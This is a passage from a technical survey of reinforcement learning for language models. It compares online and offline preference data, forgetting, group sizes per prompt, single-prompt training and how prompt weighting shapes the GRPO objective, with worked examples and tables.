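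On balance, these results agree with the coverage explanation. Under that explanation, the better source of training responses is the one that contains more of the responses the target policy would give. For a weak model, that source can be a dataset of responses from stronger models.

### Judging and generating

Another explanation is that recognising a good response is easier than writing one. Swamy and colleagues (2025) argue that this lets online training search a simpler set of policies. If a simple reward model can tell good responses from bad ones, a few comparisons may be enough to learn it. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that do best under some simple reward model, whereas offline training has to find the policy directly from the comparisons.

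An experiment by Li and colleagues, whose study of unlabelled prompts came up in the second section, bears on this. They compared three ways to use the same small set of human-style comparisons:

- DPO trains the policy on the stored responses.
- Reward-model training fits a reward model, then trains the policy on its own responses to the same prompts.
- Reward-model training with extra prompts does the same on ten times as many prompts, which have no labels.

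The table gives the distance from the best possible reward, so lower is better. The step from DPO to reward-model training shows the gain from policy-generated responses, and the last step shows the gain from extra prompts. Li and colleagues call these added responses and prompts out-of-preference data because they don't appear in the preference dataset.

| Task | DPO | Reward model, same prompts | Reward model, extra prompts |
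|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, policy and reward model use the same features | 0.087 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Linear, policy and reward model use different features | 0.487 | 0.283 | 0.269 |
| Neural networks | 0.435 | 0.323 | 0.186 |

In the linear tasks, nearly all of the improvement came from policy-generated responses. In the neural-network task from the second section, these responses reduced the gap by 0.11, and the extra prompts reduced it by 0.14. Someone comparing DPO with a full RLHF system can therefore mistake gains from a larger set of prompts for gains from on-policy sampling.

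Easier judging seems to increase the benefit of training on policy-generated responses without being necessary for it. In the first row, the reward model uses the same features as the policy and is no simpler, yet policy-generated responses still close about 20% of the gap. In the second row, where only the reward model has the right features for the task, they close about 42%.

These tasks have only four or ten possible responses to each prompt, so Li and colleagues could average over all of them exactly. A language model has to sample, and its sampling errors could be much larger. All three methods learned from the same comparisons, but the researchers did not match the amount of compute each method used.

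Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, gives a theoretical reason why judging can be quick to learn. When a reward model is trained on n comparisons from a fixed dataset generated by the reference model, the expected loss from choosing its top-ranked response instead of the best one shrinks like e^(−cn), where c is a positive constant. Reaching an expected loss of ε then takes about log(1/ε) comparisons, while earlier guarantees for recovering the whole KL-penalised policy need about 1/ε.

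The theorem assumes that the best response beats every alternative by some minimum margin. It also applies only when the reward model's top choice is all that matters, for example when developers use the reward model to select among finished responses. Kim and colleagues' lower bound doesn't conflict with the theorem, because it concerns how accurately the learner recovers the full policy. Learning which response is best may take much less fixed data than learning the right probability for every response.

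In Kim and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the same reward model labelled responses for both the fixed-data runs and the runs that kept generating new ones. Both had the benefit of easy judging, but the fixed-data runs still did worse. A good reward model seems to help most when it keeps scoring new responses.

### Reweighting fixed responses

A third group of researchers argues that stored responses can work nearly as well if training weights them differently. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build preference data, describes methods that give less weight to responses the current policy is unlikely to write.

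Nguyen and colleagues derive such a method from a weakness in DPO. Early in training, the DPO loss is approximately a constant plus two terms. One rewards the policy for widening the gap between the preferred and the rejected response, and the other penalises the square of that gap. When the current policy writes the responses, the squared term has the same gradient as the KL penalty, up to a constant factor. When the reference model writes them, the two gradients match well only while the policy is close to that model. As the policy moves away, the squared term can push probability towards responses outside the dataset, which is the likelihood displacement described in the previous section.

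Their remedy, importance sampling, multiplies the loss for each pair by

w = [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] × [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

The weight is the probability that the current policy writes the pair, divided by the probability that the reference model does. In the example of likelihood displacement, the probabilities of the two responses fell from 0.10 each to 0.08 and 0.02, so the weight is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the pair counts about a sixth as much as before. For long responses the weights can become extremely large, so Nguyen and colleagues cap them, which makes the estimate less noisy but slightly biased.

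In a small task with four possible responses, Nguyen and colleagues compared the direction of DPO's penalty term with that of the true KL gradient. With a small β the two soon diverged and could point in opposite directions, while the weighted version stayed close to the true gradient. They report that, on language models, the method reduces over-optimisation and works better than other remedies, especially when the KL penalty is weak. However, weighting can't supply responses that are missing from the dataset. The proof requires that the reference model could have written anything the policy now writes, but a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of those texts.

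Liu and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the distinction between online and offline data is incidental. Their humanline method makes two changes to a loss such as DPO's:

1. Every few steps, the reference model becomes a copy of the policy from one step earlier.
2. Before calculating the loss, the software limits the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for each token to a range from 0.22 to 4.48. A token outside this range stops contributing to the update.

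On the instruction-following task, humanline training on the fixed responses matched online training for all three methods. Humanline GRPO on fixed data took about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO but was still more than six times faster than online GRPO. The moving reference model accounted for most of the improvement, and without it the results were no better than ordinary offline training.

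This raises a doubt about other comparisons between online and offline methods, because many online methods update their reference model and offline methods usually don't. Some of the improvement attributed to fresh responses may come from updating the reference model. That can't explain all of it, since Kim and colleagues kept the original reference model in their DPO runs and fresh responses still gave better results.

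The source of the responses still mattered. Liu and colleagues sorted the fixed data by how likely each response was under the starting model. Training on the least likely quarter, with average token probabilities between about 0.36 and 0.70, gave significantly worse results than training on the rest. Their method therefore depends on fixed responses that resemble what the model might write itself.

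Liu and colleagues also tested the method with a verifiable reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, but generated responses only once every 64 steps, in batches 64 times as large, so the total amount of data was unchanged. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse under this schedule, while the humanline version matched the 59.3% accuracy of fully online training. The responses were somewhat old, but the model had still written them itself, so the result is better evidence for sampling less often than for training on other models' texts.

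Liu and colleagues base their explanation on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risky choices. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. A 20% chance of winning $100 might feel like 30%, while a 60% chance of winning $50 might feel like 50%. Liu and colleagues argue that training should sample responses in proportion to these perceived probabilities, and that on-policy sampling comes closer to them than fixed data do. They did not measure how people perceive the probabilities of a model's responses, but assumed that people misjudge them in the same way as gambles with money. The method also worked on mathematics, where human perception has no obvious role. The experiments are good evidence for the two changes to training, but much weaker for the psychological explanation.

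### What the model forgets

The studies so far measured how well a model learned the new behaviour. Training can also damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, SFT and GRPO used the same prompts. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

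Researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. With reinforcement learning, the old abilities stayed almost unchanged as the new skill improved, whereas with SFT they declined, most sharply in mathematics. The comparison accounts for differences in how much each model learned, but not for the computing time that reinforcement learning spends on generating responses.

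Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depends on how far the model moves from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence on the new task's prompts. The previous section's example with three responses to A shows why SFT and the policy gradient can move the model different distances. The two good responses have probability 0.2 each and the bad one has 0.6. Of the policies that give only good responses, the one that splits its probability evenly between them is closest to the original, with a KL divergence of log(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.92. The exact policy gradient leads to this even split because it raises the probability of both good responses equally. If the SFT dataset contains only one of the good responses, SFT moves all the probability to that response, and the divergence is log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61.

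One test of the idea used a small task in which a network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image, so many solutions were equally accurate. The KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever method had trained the network. In the language-model experiments, it accounted for 71%.

They then calculated the accurate labels closest to the network's original behaviour and used those for SFT. This caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning produced the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself. On-policy sampling is therefore one way to find a solution close to the original network, but training on a suitable fixed dataset can also find one.

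Lai and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they attributed this to its use of negative examples, bad responses that the model learns to make less often. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation with an on-policy method that learned only from successes. This method also preserved old abilities well, which suggests that the cause is sampling responses from the model itself.

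*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different set of methods. REINFORCE limited forgetting as well as GRPO did, so GRPO's way of calculating advantages doesn't explain the effect. SFT on responses sampled once from the initial model caused severe forgetting. SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new responses at the start of each pass through the data, though reinforcement learning still did best. SFT on responses collected during a reinforcement-learning run also reduced forgetting.

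Lambert relates these findings to the two directions of KL divergence. But the direction can't be the only cause, because SFT with regularly refreshed responses caused less forgetting even though it still minimised the forward KL.

The severe forgetting after a single round of sampling is also hard to explain with Shenfeld and colleagues' account. In the example, sampling from the original policy and keeping only the good responses gives exactly the even split, which is the closest accurate solution. The difference may arise because repeated passes over a limited set of responses pull the model towards those particular texts.

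Training on fresh responses does not always cause less forgetting than training on fixed data. Kim and colleagues' later chat experiments, which used a learned reward, included six benchmarks of older abilities. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 66.8 before training to 67.1 after DPO with either fixed or fresh responses. On grade-school mathematics, the score rose from 75.9 to 76.5 with fixed responses and to 77.3 with fresh ones. Neither version of DPO showed the losses that Shenfeld and colleagues had found with SFT.

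## How many prompts, and how many responses to each?

Generating responses takes most of the computing time, so developers have to decide how to divide a limited number of responses among prompts. An update with 64 responses could use 64 prompts with one response each, or 8 prompts with 8 responses each. The average reward is an unbiased estimate of the expected reward in both cases, but the estimate from 8 prompts is usually noisier.

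### The variance of an average

Suppose training draws N prompts and generates M responses to each, so the total is T = NM. The average reward of the batch varies for two reasons:

- The prompts in the batch may be easier or harder than usual. The between-prompt variance, V_between, is the variance across prompts of the policy's average reward.
- The responses may be better or worse than usual for their prompts. The within-prompt variance, V_within, is the variance of the reward among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts.

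Once the prompt is known, its M responses are independent, so averaging them divides the within-prompt variance by M. It does nothing to the between-prompt variance, because all M responses share the prompt. The average reward of one group therefore has variance V_between + V_within/M. Averaging over N independently drawn prompts divides this by N, and substituting N = T/M gives

variance of the batch average = V_between/N + V_within/(NM) = (M × V_between + V_within)/T

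In the running example, the policy's average reward is 0.4 on A and 0.8 on B, and the overall average is 0.5. The two variances are

- V_between = 0.75 × (0.4 − 0.5)² + 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5)² = 0.03, and
- V_within = 0.75 × 0.24 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.22.

The table shows three ways to spend 64 responses.

| Responses per prompt, M | Prompts, N | Variance of the average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
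| 1 | 64 | (0.03 + 0.22)/64 ≈ 0.0039 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 8 | (0.24 + 0.22)/64 ≈ 0.0072 | 0.08 |
| 64 | 1 | (1.92 + 0.22)/64 ≈ 0.0334 | 0.18 |

With eight responses per prompt, the 64 responses are only as informative as about 35 independent prompt-response pairs. By this measure, one response per prompt is best unless all prompts have the same average reward.

Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, derive the same formula to estimate how far apart two language models are, but the algebra holds for any quantity calculated from a prompt and a response. They state that their conclusion assumes more independent prompts are available and take no effort to obtain. If obtaining each new prompt takes as much effort as generating c responses, the best M is instead about √(c × V_within/V_between). In the example, eight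 responses per prompt would be best if a prompt took about as much effort as nine responses.

The variance of the gradient follows the same rule, with larger differences. For the two logits in the example, with each prompt's true average reward as the baseline, the between-prompt variance is 0.0156 and the within-prompt variance is 0.0216. With 64 responses in total, the variance of the gradient is about 0.0006 for M = 1 and 0.0023 for M = 8, almost four times as much.

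*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) tests this on language models by comparing, at several points in training, one response to each prompt with eight responses to an eighth as many prompts. Both used baselines calculated beforehand from eight separate responses, so baseline quality was the same. The gradient had higher variance with eight responses per prompt.

### Why training still samples groups

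That comparison assumed the baselines were known, but real training has to estimate them. GRPO and RLOO do this using other responses to the same prompt, so they need at least two responses per prompt. With the earlier rewards of −4 and −5 and no baseline, the gradient from one response to each of 64 prompts has a variance of about 0.069. Sampling eight responses to each of eight prompts and using RLOO baselines reduces the variance to 0.0025, even though it covers fewer prompts. A developer could also subtract the batch's average reward from every reward, but this works poorly when the reward model scores all responses to some prompts much higher than all responses to others. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* proposes estimating the baseline from the policy's internal states, which would make large groups unnecessary to calculate baselines.

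Groups also make it more likely that the policy finds a good response to a hard prompt. If each response is good with probability p, the chance of at least one good response among M is

1 − (1 − p)^M

Suppose that p is 0.05 and that all the prompts in the batch are this hard.

| Responses per prompt | Chance of at least one good response | Prompts in a budget of 64 | Expected prompts with a good response | Expected prompts with both good and bad responses |
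|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 64 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 8 | 34% | 8 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 56% | 4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 96% | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Larger groups make success on any given prompt much more likely, but the expected total number of good responses is 64 × 0.05 = 3.2 in every row, and small groups spread these over more prompts. By this formula, large groups are therefore better mainly when hard prompts are limited and each one needs a success. With a group baseline, only the prompts in the last column contribute to the update.

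In GRPO, a small group also weakens the average update on a hard prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates the size of the average update relative to that of a very large group. For a prompt that the policy solves half the time, a group of 8 gives 93% of the large-group update and a group of 11 gives 95%. For a prompt it solves 5% of the time, a group of 8 gives only 54%, and reaching 95% takes 69 responses. The update is weaker because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO doesn't, so its average update is the same for any group of two or more, although individual updates are still noisier with small groups.

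### How the best group size changes with the budget

These calculations describe a single batch, but training consists of many updates, each of which changes the policy. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied the whole run. They measured the budget in generated responses:

C = prompts per batch × responses per prompt × number of updates

They asked which combination produces the best model for a fixed C. The experiments used three models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct) and took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors. The models solved mathematics problems, an automatic check gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and the main training algorithm was GRPO.

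The researchers sorted problems by how often Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved them in 16 attempts. The easy set had 6,000 problems with success rates between 30% and 60%. The hard set had 5,000 problems that the model solved at most once. In the main experiments, they varied the number of prompts per batch from 32 to 1,024 and responses per prompt from 8 to 2,048, within limits on the total batch size. They scored each model on 300 held-out problems of the same difficulty.

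Changing the batch size can destabilise training, which would make the comparison unfair, so Cheng and colleagues looked for settings that worked across the whole range of batch sizes. They increased the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter change, in proportion to the square root of the batch size. On easy problems, they added a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output to stop the policy from settling too early on one way of answering. They left out both additions on hard problems, where they made training unstable.

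On both the easy and hard sets, the best number of responses per prompt, or group size, rose with the budget and then levelled off. Runs with small groups improved quickly and then stopped, while runs with large groups started slowly and kept improving for longer. With 32 prompts per batch, the best group size on the easy set levelled off at 512, even when the researchers tried groups of 2,048. On the hard set it levelled off at a smaller size, and groups of 512 gave worse final results.

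Harder problems call for smaller groups, even though rare successes are a reason to sample more. Cheng and colleagues explain that very large groups use many responses on problems that the model still can't solve. With smaller groups, the same budget allows more updates, which improve the model on the problems where it already has some success.

Large groups helped for different reasons on the two sets. The researchers gave each model four attempts at every held-out problem and counted the problems it solved at least once and those it solved all four times. On the easy set, solving a problem all four times required larger groups than solving it at least once, so the extra responses mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. On the hard set, larger groups mattered most for solving a problem at least once, so they mainly extended the range of problems the model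 could solve. On a set of problems that the starting model had failed in all 128 attempts, larger groups increased the number solved at least once, but the number solved every time was highest with groups of 64.

### Why large groups helped

A better baseline seems to explain little of the gain. Cheng and colleagues compared three runs with 128 prompts per batch. The first generated 256 responses per prompt and trained on all of them, and the second generated and trained on 64. The third generated 256 to calculate the advantages but trained on a random 64. The third run did about as well as the run with 64 responses, and the run that trained on all 256 did best.

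They conclude that the benefit comes from exploring more responses. However, training on 256 responses also makes the gradient less noisy, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Runs with PPO, which gets its baseline from a value model, support the view that large groups do more than supply a baseline. Larger groups again did better on hard problems for the same budget, though the differences between large group sizes were smaller on easy problems.

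Theory for a single problem favours more updates over larger groups. In a simple model where every response has its own logit, Cheng and colleagues show that the gap to the best policy after t updates with n responses each is at most about

A/(n × t) + B/t

where A and B are constants. Doubling either n or t halves the first term, which comes from sampling noise, but only more updates reduce the second. For a fixed budget n × t, small groups should therefore win, which is the opposite of what the researchers found with large budgets.

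Their explanation is interference, where an update that improves the policy on one problem can make it worse on another. The running example has no interference because each prompt has its own logit, but a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. In the experiments, the model's success rate on some problems from the easy set fell from at least 30% originally to near zero by the end of training. For the same number of generated responses, groups of 128 led to more even progress across problems than groups of 8. This fits the explanation, but the researchers did not directly measure how much an update for one problem harmed performance on another.

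The number of prompts per batch mattered less than the group size. On the easy set, changing the number of prompts moved the validation reward by 1.9%, while changing the group size moved it by 9.2%. On the hard set, the figures were 2.2% and 3.1%. This doesn't contradict the variance formula, because the formula assumes a supply of new prompts and these runs drew on a fixed set, with long runs reusing each prompt many times. With 32 prompts per batch, one pass through the easy set takes about 188 updates, so prompts missing from one batch appear in later ones. On the easy set with the batch fixed at 8,192 responses, short runs did best with more prompts and long runs with more responses to each prompt. On the hard set, the best split changed irregularly with training length.

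The total number of prompts still limits the useful group size. With only 500 problems, the best group size levelled off at 256, and groups of 512 led to overfitting. Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing the group size according to the budget, including only as many prompts per batch as stable training needs, and using the rest of the budget for updates. The levelling-off point varied between models and datasets, so a figure such as 512 doesn't carry over to other projects.

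An earlier paper, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), found a similar pattern over a smaller range. Its experiments used 7-billion-parameter models trained on mathematics with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses. Small groups did better with little computing power, and large groups did better with more. For a given number of different prompts, groups of 32 always did best.

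Results outside mathematics vary more. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the score on one task rose from 0.17 with 8 responses per prompt to 0.65 with 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. On another task, most of the gain had come by 32 responses. The number of responses made almost no difference in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), where a model learns to find items on a computer screen. The average score was 63.4 with 4 responses per prompt, 63.3 with 8 and 63.5 with 32.

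### Earlier evidence with a learned reward

The experiments in *IsoCompute Playbook* used an automatic check. For learned rewards, the closest comparison is an older paper by Hou, Du and colleagues (2024). *Does RLHF Scale?* trained a 9-billion-parameter chat model using PPO and a reward model. The reward model was trained on human preferences and, for mathematics and programming, on labels marking answers as correct or incorrect. The policy generated 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 responses to each prompt.

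Most of the improvement came from increasing the number of responses per prompt from one to four, and the gains then slowed. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the average score on five tests of reasoning, programming and knowledge was 50.7 before reinforcement learning, 52.3 after training with four responses per prompt and 53.0 with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average was 53.5 with four and 53.6 with sixteen. On AlignBench, which measures how well a model's responses match human preferences, scores dropped markedly at sixteen. Hou and colleagues advise using four or eight.

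The batch grew with the number of responses per prompt, so every run made the same number of updates, but runs with more responses used more computing power. The results therefore show what extra responses add, but not whether using the same computing power for more updates would have worked better. The study also tested no more than 16 responses per prompt, while much of the range in *IsoCompute Playbook* is above that.

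When Hou and colleagues trained on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward kept rising, but test scores improved quickly at the start and then hardly changed. They suggest that errors in the reward model could explain why the scores levelled off. If so, sampling more responses would not help much, because the reward model would score all of them with the same errors. The study is from December 2024 and used one family of models, so it is weak evidence about the gains possible with current reward models.

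To train the reward model itself, the researchers used up to 11,000 mathematics questions with up to 40 solutions each. For datasets of the same size, having more questions gave clearly better results than having more solutions per question. We would expect this from the variance formula, because here both the questions and the solutions were fixed before training.

### Training on a single prompt

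In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO, using only one problem in each run. Training on one geometry problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

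Another problem that worked well is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do everything except the last step, finding the cube root of 2,048. In 128 attempts, 57.8% of its answers were 12.7 or 12.70, which is correct to one decimal place, and 6.3% were 12.8, the slightly wrong reference answer in the dataset. Training on this problem raised the MATH500 score to a peak of 74.0%.

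One prompt can supply many training pairs because the policy writes a new response each time. Wang and colleagues filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and generated eight responses to each copy, or 1,024 per step. By step 1,400, when the model began to overfit the wind problem, it had generated about 1.4 million responses. These could differ in method, wording and mistakes, and each update changed the distribution they were sampled from.

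The model reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training problem within 100 steps, which left few wrong responses to learn from. When it trained on the geometry problem, its average test score still rose by another 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. A bonus for varied output contributed to this gain. Without the bonus, training on the wind problem brought little improvement after about step 150. Late in training, the model's reasoning on the wind problem became a mix of correct steps and multilingual nonsense, but its responses to test problems stayed readable and accurate.

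Much of the improvement came from abilities the model already had. Before training, it sometimes repeated meaningless text and never gave a final answer, and Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain from some problems, and from the full dataset, to better formatting. Training on a problem with a wrong reference answer, which the model almost never matched, still raised the MATH500 score by 18.0 points. Training on the bonus for varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised it by 27.4 points. The wind problem brought a clear gain beyond formatting, but the jump from 36.0% to over 70% greatly overstates how much mathematics the model learned from it.

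The effect also appeared in other models, though it was often smaller. Training on the wind problem raised the six-benchmark average of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.4% to 40.2%, compared with 42.8% for the full dataset. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average rose from 17.5% to 19.0%, and the full dataset raised it only to 19.8%. A follow-up paper, *Beyond Variance* (2026), pairs a hard problem that the model occasionally solves with an easy one that it occasionally gets wrong, so that training includes both rare successes and rare failures.

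In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested when a single prompt is enough. They trained two models for 300 steps on either one selected prompt or the full dataset, using mathematics problems for the mathematics test and logic puzzles for the logic tests.

| Model and test | Before training | One selected prompt | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
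| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Operation tests whether a model can apply newly defined mathematical operations, and SynLogic is a collection of logic puzzles. Training on a single prompt helped only where the model already suited the task, which Wu and colleagues measured by how often at least one of several attempts was correct. On SynLogic, where both models started near zero, training on one prompt brought no gains, while the full dataset brought large ones. The full dataset gave the best result in every comparison.

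Memorised test problems could explain part of the MATH500 result. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the rest word for word 21% of the time. It never did so for Operation problems, yet training on a single prompt helped there too, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. The choice of prompt made only a modest difference. Training on one or two randomly chosen mathematics problems gave MATH500 scores of 58.7 and 63.0. Training on many problems with random rewards gave 57.5, which again suggests that much of the gain did not depend on learning from correct answers.

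The models also never solved the selected logic puzzle at the start, so they had no differences in reward to learn from. Wu and colleagues therefore tried puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved in 1 or 5 of 16 attempts. The models soon learned to solve these and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on other types.

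## How does the choice of prompts change the objective?

The prompt distribution is part of the objective. In J(θ) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π_θ(y|x) r(x, y), D(x) multiplies the policy's expected reward on prompt x, so it determines how much an improvement on that prompt raises J. In the running example, training draws prompt A three times out of four. Suppose a developer swaps the shares of A and B without changing the policy.

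| | A 0.75, B 0.25 | A 0.25, B 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.50 | 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.70 |
| Gradient for A's logit | 0.75 × 0.24 = 0.18 | 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 |
| Gradient for B's logit | 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04 | 0.75 × 0.16 = 0.12 |

The expected reward rises by 0.20 although no response has improved, so rewards from two training runs are comparable only if the runs use the same prompts. The swap also changes the gradient for A from more than four times the gradient for B to half of it.

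The scale of the reward can have the same effect. If the reward model scored good and bad responses to B three points apart instead of one, B's gradient would triple, just as if B's share had tripled.

If each prompt has its own logit, D affects only how fast the policy improves on each prompt. The best response to A is the same whether A makes up 75% of the data or 25%. This is also true with a KL penalty, because the first section's formula for the best policy treats each prompt separately and doesn't contain D.

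D affects the final policy when prompts compete. Suppose the policy has one parameter, the probability q of writing a short response, and uses it for both prompts. Only short responses to A and long responses to B are good. The expected reward is 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, where every response to A is good and every response to B is bad. If A made up 25% of the prompts and B 75%, the best q would be 0. A real language model can respond differently to different prompts, so they compete less, but the interference described in the previous section shows that they still compete.

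### Whose requests set the weights

Ouyang and colleagues published a breakdown of the customer requests in InstructGPT's reward-model dataset, using types assigned by labelers. Generation, meaning open-ended writing such as stories, made up 45.6% of the requests, and closed question answering, where the answer is in a supplied text, made up 2.6%.

If the reinforcement-learning prompts had the same mix, raising the average reward on generation by 0.1 would add 0.0456 to the objective, while the same improvement in closed question answering would add only 0.0026. This roughly 18-fold difference comes from what customers happened to request and from the cap of 200 prompts per user, without anyone having to decide that generation mattered more.

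Customers' habits therefore shaped the prompt distribution, even though the reward reflected labelers' judgments. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that these customers don't represent everyone who uses language models. OpenAI had admitted them from a waiting list that began with its employees, which biased the group towards people in those employees' networks.

### Prompts that give no gradient

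Developers also change the weights deliberately, most often by filtering prompts by difficulty. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of p, all n responses to a prompt earn the same reward with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

Every advantage in such a group is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calls these groups silent. If the policy solves a prompt 90% of the time, a group of eight responses to that prompt is silent 43% of the time. In the running example, the figure is about 2% for A and 17% for B.

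The same paper applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with records of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. The formula predicts that 44% of the problems would give no gradient with groups of 8, and 17% with groups of 64. Drawing groups of 8 directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula fits well. The model had solved 7.2% of the problems in all 64 attempts and 4.0% in none.

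A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so groups with no training signal are uncommon. The equivalent problem is a group whose scores differ only by noise.

### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a way to fill each batch with useful prompts, called dynamic sampling:

1. The software draws prompts from the dataset, and the policy generates a group of responses to each one (16 in the paper's experiments).
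2. The software drops every prompt whose responses were all correct or all incorrect.
3. If too few prompts remain, it draws more and repeats the process until the batch is full.
4. The policy trains on the full batch.

*DAPO* reports training Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and adding its changes to GRPO one at a time. Dynamic sampling, the last change, raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. It requires extra generation, but the paper argues that this need not slow training much, because the longest responses usually determine how long a generation step takes.

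The prompts in the batch no longer follow D. The probability that a prompt ends up in the batch is proportional to

D(x) × [1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ]

and p depends on the policy. With groups of eight, A makes up 78% of the kept prompts in the running example, compared with 75% of the dataset. If training raises the success rates from 0.4 to 0.6 on A and from 0.8 to 0.95 on B, A's share grows to 90%.

The average reward in the batch also becomes a poor measure of progress. When the policy solves B 95% of the time, only 85% of the responses in the remaining groups are correct, because the filter has removed the groups in which every response was correct.

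### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO changes the weights of prompts without dropping any of them. As described in the third section, it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a very large group, the average reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update for one prompt is

E[(r(x, y) − p) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇p / √(p(1 − p))

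The derivative of 2 arcsin(√p) with respect to p is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so this update is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p). The basic policy gradient maximises the average success rate, while GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p), which rises steeply when p is close to 0 or 1 and more gently in between. A small increase in p counts 4.6 times as much as under the basic objective when p is 0.05 or 0.95, and twice as much when p is 0.5.

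In the running example, the gradients become 0.18/0.49 ≈ 0.37 for A and 0.04/0.40 = 0.10 for B. The basic policy gradient would point in the same direction as their weighted sum if training drew A 71% of the time instead of 75%.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this uneven weighting a question-level difficulty bias. They also criticise GRPO for dividing each response's loss by its length. This gives long wrong answers a smaller penalty per token than short ones, which encourages long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") removes both this division and the one that causes the difficulty bias. It stopped incorrect responses from growing steadily longer and kept the model's reasoning performance. Because it made both changes together, this result is weak evidence about the effect of the difficulty weighting alone.

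Davis and Recht see the division as a choice of objective. They show that many algorithms for 0/1 rewards maximise the average of some increasing function of p, and that how an algorithm weights responses determines the function. The table lists four such functions, and its last column gives the share of A in the dataset that would make the basic policy gradient point in the same direction.

| Function of p | Weight of a small gain in p | Weight for A (p = 0.4) | Weight for B (p = 0.8) | Equivalent share of A |
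|---|---|---|---|---|
| p (basic policy gradient) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| 2 arcsin(√p) (GRPO) | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 2.04 | 2.50 | 71% |
| log p (sampling until a success) | 1/p | 2.50 | 1.25 | 86% |
| log(p/(1 − p)) (dividing by the variance) | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 4.17 | 6.25 | 67% |

Davis and Recht also give a recipe for finding weights that approximate any smooth function of p. If the dataset has only one question, all of these functions lead to the same optimization problem. They compare the debate over GRPO to the older debate over loss functions for classifiers, where the best choice varies by task.

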